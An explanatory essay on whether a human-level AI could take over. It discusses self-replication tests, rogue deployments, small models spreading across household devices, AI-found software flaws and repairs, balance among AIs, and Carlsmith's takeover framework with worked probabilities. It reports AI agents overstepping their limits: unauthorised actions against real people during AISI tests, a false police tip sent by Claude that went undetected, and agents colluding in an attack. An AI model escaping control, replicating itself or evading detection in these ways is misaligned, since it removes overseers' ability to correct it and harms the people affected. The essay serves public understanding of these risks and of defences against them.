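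Even a well-protected site would eventually need new chips, so a human-level AI would need many people to keep working for it. That gives people some leverage, but only if enough of them refuse at the same time. Dictators also depend on farmers and electricians, who keep working because anyone who refused alone would be punished.

### Can AI models copy themselves and keep running?

People can switch off only the copies of an AI that they know about. AISI therefore uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test whether models can copy themselves to other computers and stay there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

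The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and keeping their access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60% chance of completing each of five steps has about an 8% chance of completing all five. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that AISI saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously, even as models' ability to do so grew.

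METR studied a related danger, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

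In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that much smaller models might be only months away from copying themselves between household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Small models could already do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they combined them. Stronger models could do the whole sequence in simplified tests.

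Such a program would have no central computer that anyone could switch off, but it would probably spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would become about a million in two months. Defenders would have much more time to respond than they had with NotPetya, which spread around the world in hours. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect, but also to prepare for a world where these programs "are here to stay".

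A million television boxes running small models would be much less capable than a million engineers. The most capable models need far better hardware and are hard to move secretly. Experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that copying hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably attract attention. One of them said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently copy itself this way because it needs too many resources.

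Some agents avoid this problem by copying themselves without the model. The essay *personality self replicators* describes agents that consist of a few small text files and use a model running elsewhere. They can copy themselves easily, but they stop working if the model's owner recognises them and cuts them off. According to the essay, they are like computer viruses and are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, although the versions that spread best would soon become the most common.

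In late 2026, the AIs that would be hardest to remove are weak, and the strongest are the easiest to find. This may change, because a given level of ability takes less computing power each year.

### Defenders have AI too

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program before its owners fix it, and the owners can use AI to search for flaws too. They can also use AI to prove that a program doesn't have certain flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are freely available code that other programs use. Such proofs once took experts years, including 20 person-years to verify the core of a single operating system, seL4.

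Programmers usually look for flaws by running a program on many inputs, but they can't try them all. The number of possible files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that used mathematical proof to check software libraries. Software turned the libraries' existing tests into exact mathematical statements, and Claude then proved that no input up to that size could make the tested code crash. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

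The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip that few phones or laptops use as their main processor. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells this kind of verification, also stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its model of the program and its description of what the program should do. For example, a banking program that was proven never to crash might still send money to anyone who asked for it.

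Most software has no such proofs, so its owners have to find and repair flaws, and repair has become the slower part. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic lets selected organisations search for flaws with its Mythos models. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software to the people who maintain it, and keeps a public list. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings on the list, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

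The list makes repair look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. The list is better evidence about repair in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Large companies build their products on this code, so an unrepaired flaw in a small project can affect many products.

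One such volunteer, a programmer known as pancake, maintains the analysis tool radare2 as a hobby. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner arrived in one email, none of them false alarms. The project's rules call for publishing and fixing any known flaw within 24 hours. By comparison, more than 100 developers worked for about two months on the AI-assisted effort that produced 271 repairs to Firefox.

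AI can write repairs too, but maintainers can't always trust them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The models seldom succeeded completely. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or wrote code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to check their repairs.

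So far, attackers have not exploited a larger share of the flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) gives figures from the same security company that counted the Glasswing repairs. By mid-November, the public record for 2026 contained more than 100,000 flaws, over twice the total for 2025, and the share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws still rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

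Fixing most of a program's flaws may not be enough to keep an attacker out. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker finds 10 of them at random. If the defenders have fixed 50, the attacker almost certainly knows at least one unfixed flaw. If they have fixed 95, the chance is still 42%.

However, two copies of the same model would tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who searched first and repaired everything they found would leave much less for the attacker. A human-level AI might therefore have little advantage over defenders who used an equally good model. Defenders lose this benefit when repairs are delayed for months, because an attacker's AI can find the same flaws in the meantime.

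### Would other AIs keep a rogue one in check?

People disagree deeply about what matters, yet most trade, argue and go to court instead of trying to conquer one another. One reason is that people who fight opponents of similar strength usually lose more than they gain. The same might be true of a human-level AI that turned against its owners. If it had 1% of the world's AI computing power, AIs working for people could use the other 99% to find it, trace its money and repair the damage.

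Karnofsky points out that this balance would fail if the other AIs joined the rebellion. Agents from a single developer worked together without permission in the Hugging Face attack, but there is little evidence about whether AIs from rival developers would. If most companies used copies of one model, a single fault could turn many of their AIs against them at once. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about preventing any one AI from gaining enough power to take over than about preventing AIs with different values from gaining it together.

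A balance among AIs also offers little protection where destruction is easier than defence. If one AI helped someone release a dangerous disease, a thousand others could help design a vaccine, but factories would still need time to make it, and doctors would need time to give it to people. Other AIs are more useful against a takeover, because an AI that seized power would have to keep defending it.

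The defending AIs could also be too slow. A hostile AI can break into a hospital's computers without asking, while an AI that obeys the law may have to wait for the hospital's permission before it can help.

Finally, a balance of power among AIs doesn't necessarily keep people in charge. In medieval Europe, powerful barons could stop a king from ruling as he pleased, but this did little for their peasants. AIs strong enough to restrain one another might similarly divide power among themselves. People would benefit only if some of the strong AIs remained under human control or cared about human interests.

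### Do early failures give enough warning?

An AI only as capable as people would make mistakes, and its early failures might alarm people into acting. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would respond in time. He compares AIs to a population ready to revolt, whose members mostly avoid small, hopeless attacks but move quickly when they see a chance to win together. In his account, a few AIs cause trouble from time to time, but nobody stops using AI because of it.

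The summer of 2026 provided a partial test, because several organisations' AI agents, including AISI's, reached real systems during security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of an exercise with several models, with access to the live internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened. AISI published its account a week later.

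Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Such changes make the same kind of accident less likely during tests, but they do much less to prevent it in ordinary use, where many agents need the internet to do their jobs. They may even hide problems, since a test without internet access can't show how a model would behave with it.

AISI and Anthropic responded to problems they had noticed. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for two months, even though Claude made no serious attempt to hide it. A more careful AI might go unnoticed for longer. If developers correct only the behaviour they catch, they may end up with AIs that are better at avoiding detection.

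Outside investigators can help, but they rely on the companies' cooperation. METR let any company withdraw from its study without explanation until the company had approved the use of its confidential information. It also let companies remove some details and omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. It kept the right to publish its findings without the companies' approval. It hoped to repeat the study in late 2026.

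Warnings may be better than Karnofsky expects, because a capable AI that waits for a good opportunity can't make earlier, weaker models wait too. Developers release new models every few months, so a less careful model may well try something and fail before a more careful one is ready. Whether this helps depends on what people change after the failure. The 2026 incidents led to quick improvements in testing, but there is less evidence that they made power grids, banks or other companies harder to attack.

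### Why no level of intelligence marks the danger line

Carlsmith's framework separates three conditions for AI takeover. An AI must be able to plan and carry out a takeover, have goals that a takeover would serve, and be in a situation that makes an attempt worthwhile. That situation includes the AI's chance of success, which depends on the world's defences as well as its own abilities.

Carlsmith observes that the usual arguments about superintelligence assume an AI that could take over easily, by many routes, and would almost certainly succeed. If people blocked one route, it would use another. A weaker AI may have only a few routes, such as breaking into data centres or deceiving particular people, so blocking each of them meaningfully lowers its chance of taking over.

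Suppose a takeover requires four steps, such as escaping, hiding, gaining resources and resisting the human response, and an AI has a 50% chance at each. Its chance of completing all four is about 6%. If it could try ten independent routes like this, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 48%. If better defences halved its chance at every step, that figure would fall to about 4%, even though the AI would be just as intelligent. Its actual chance would probably be lower in both cases, because people who discovered one attempt would be more careful afterwards.

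Defences can also deter a takeover attempt without making it impossible. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continuing to work for people at 60. An attempt is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 60% chance of success. If the AI valued failure at −100, it would need more than an 80% chance. Deterrence works only if the AI estimates its chances correctly, since an overconfident one might attack anyway and do a lot of damage before it failed.

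The capability needed for a takeover can therefore rise or fall while the models stay the same. Programmers raise it by repairing software, hospitals by keeping staff who can work without AI, and data centres by checking who is using their computers. Companies and armies lower it when they give AI systems more money, machinery and weapons to control. Developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a model that was harmless at release could become dangerous a few years later because the world around it had changed.

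A test of dangerous capabilities can show that a model is able to take over a certain kind of network, but the danger depends on how many important networks are still that weak. Carlsmith hopes that people will use AIs that are too weak to take over to strengthen the world's defences before more capable ones arrive, for example by improving computer security, alignment research and cooperation between governments.
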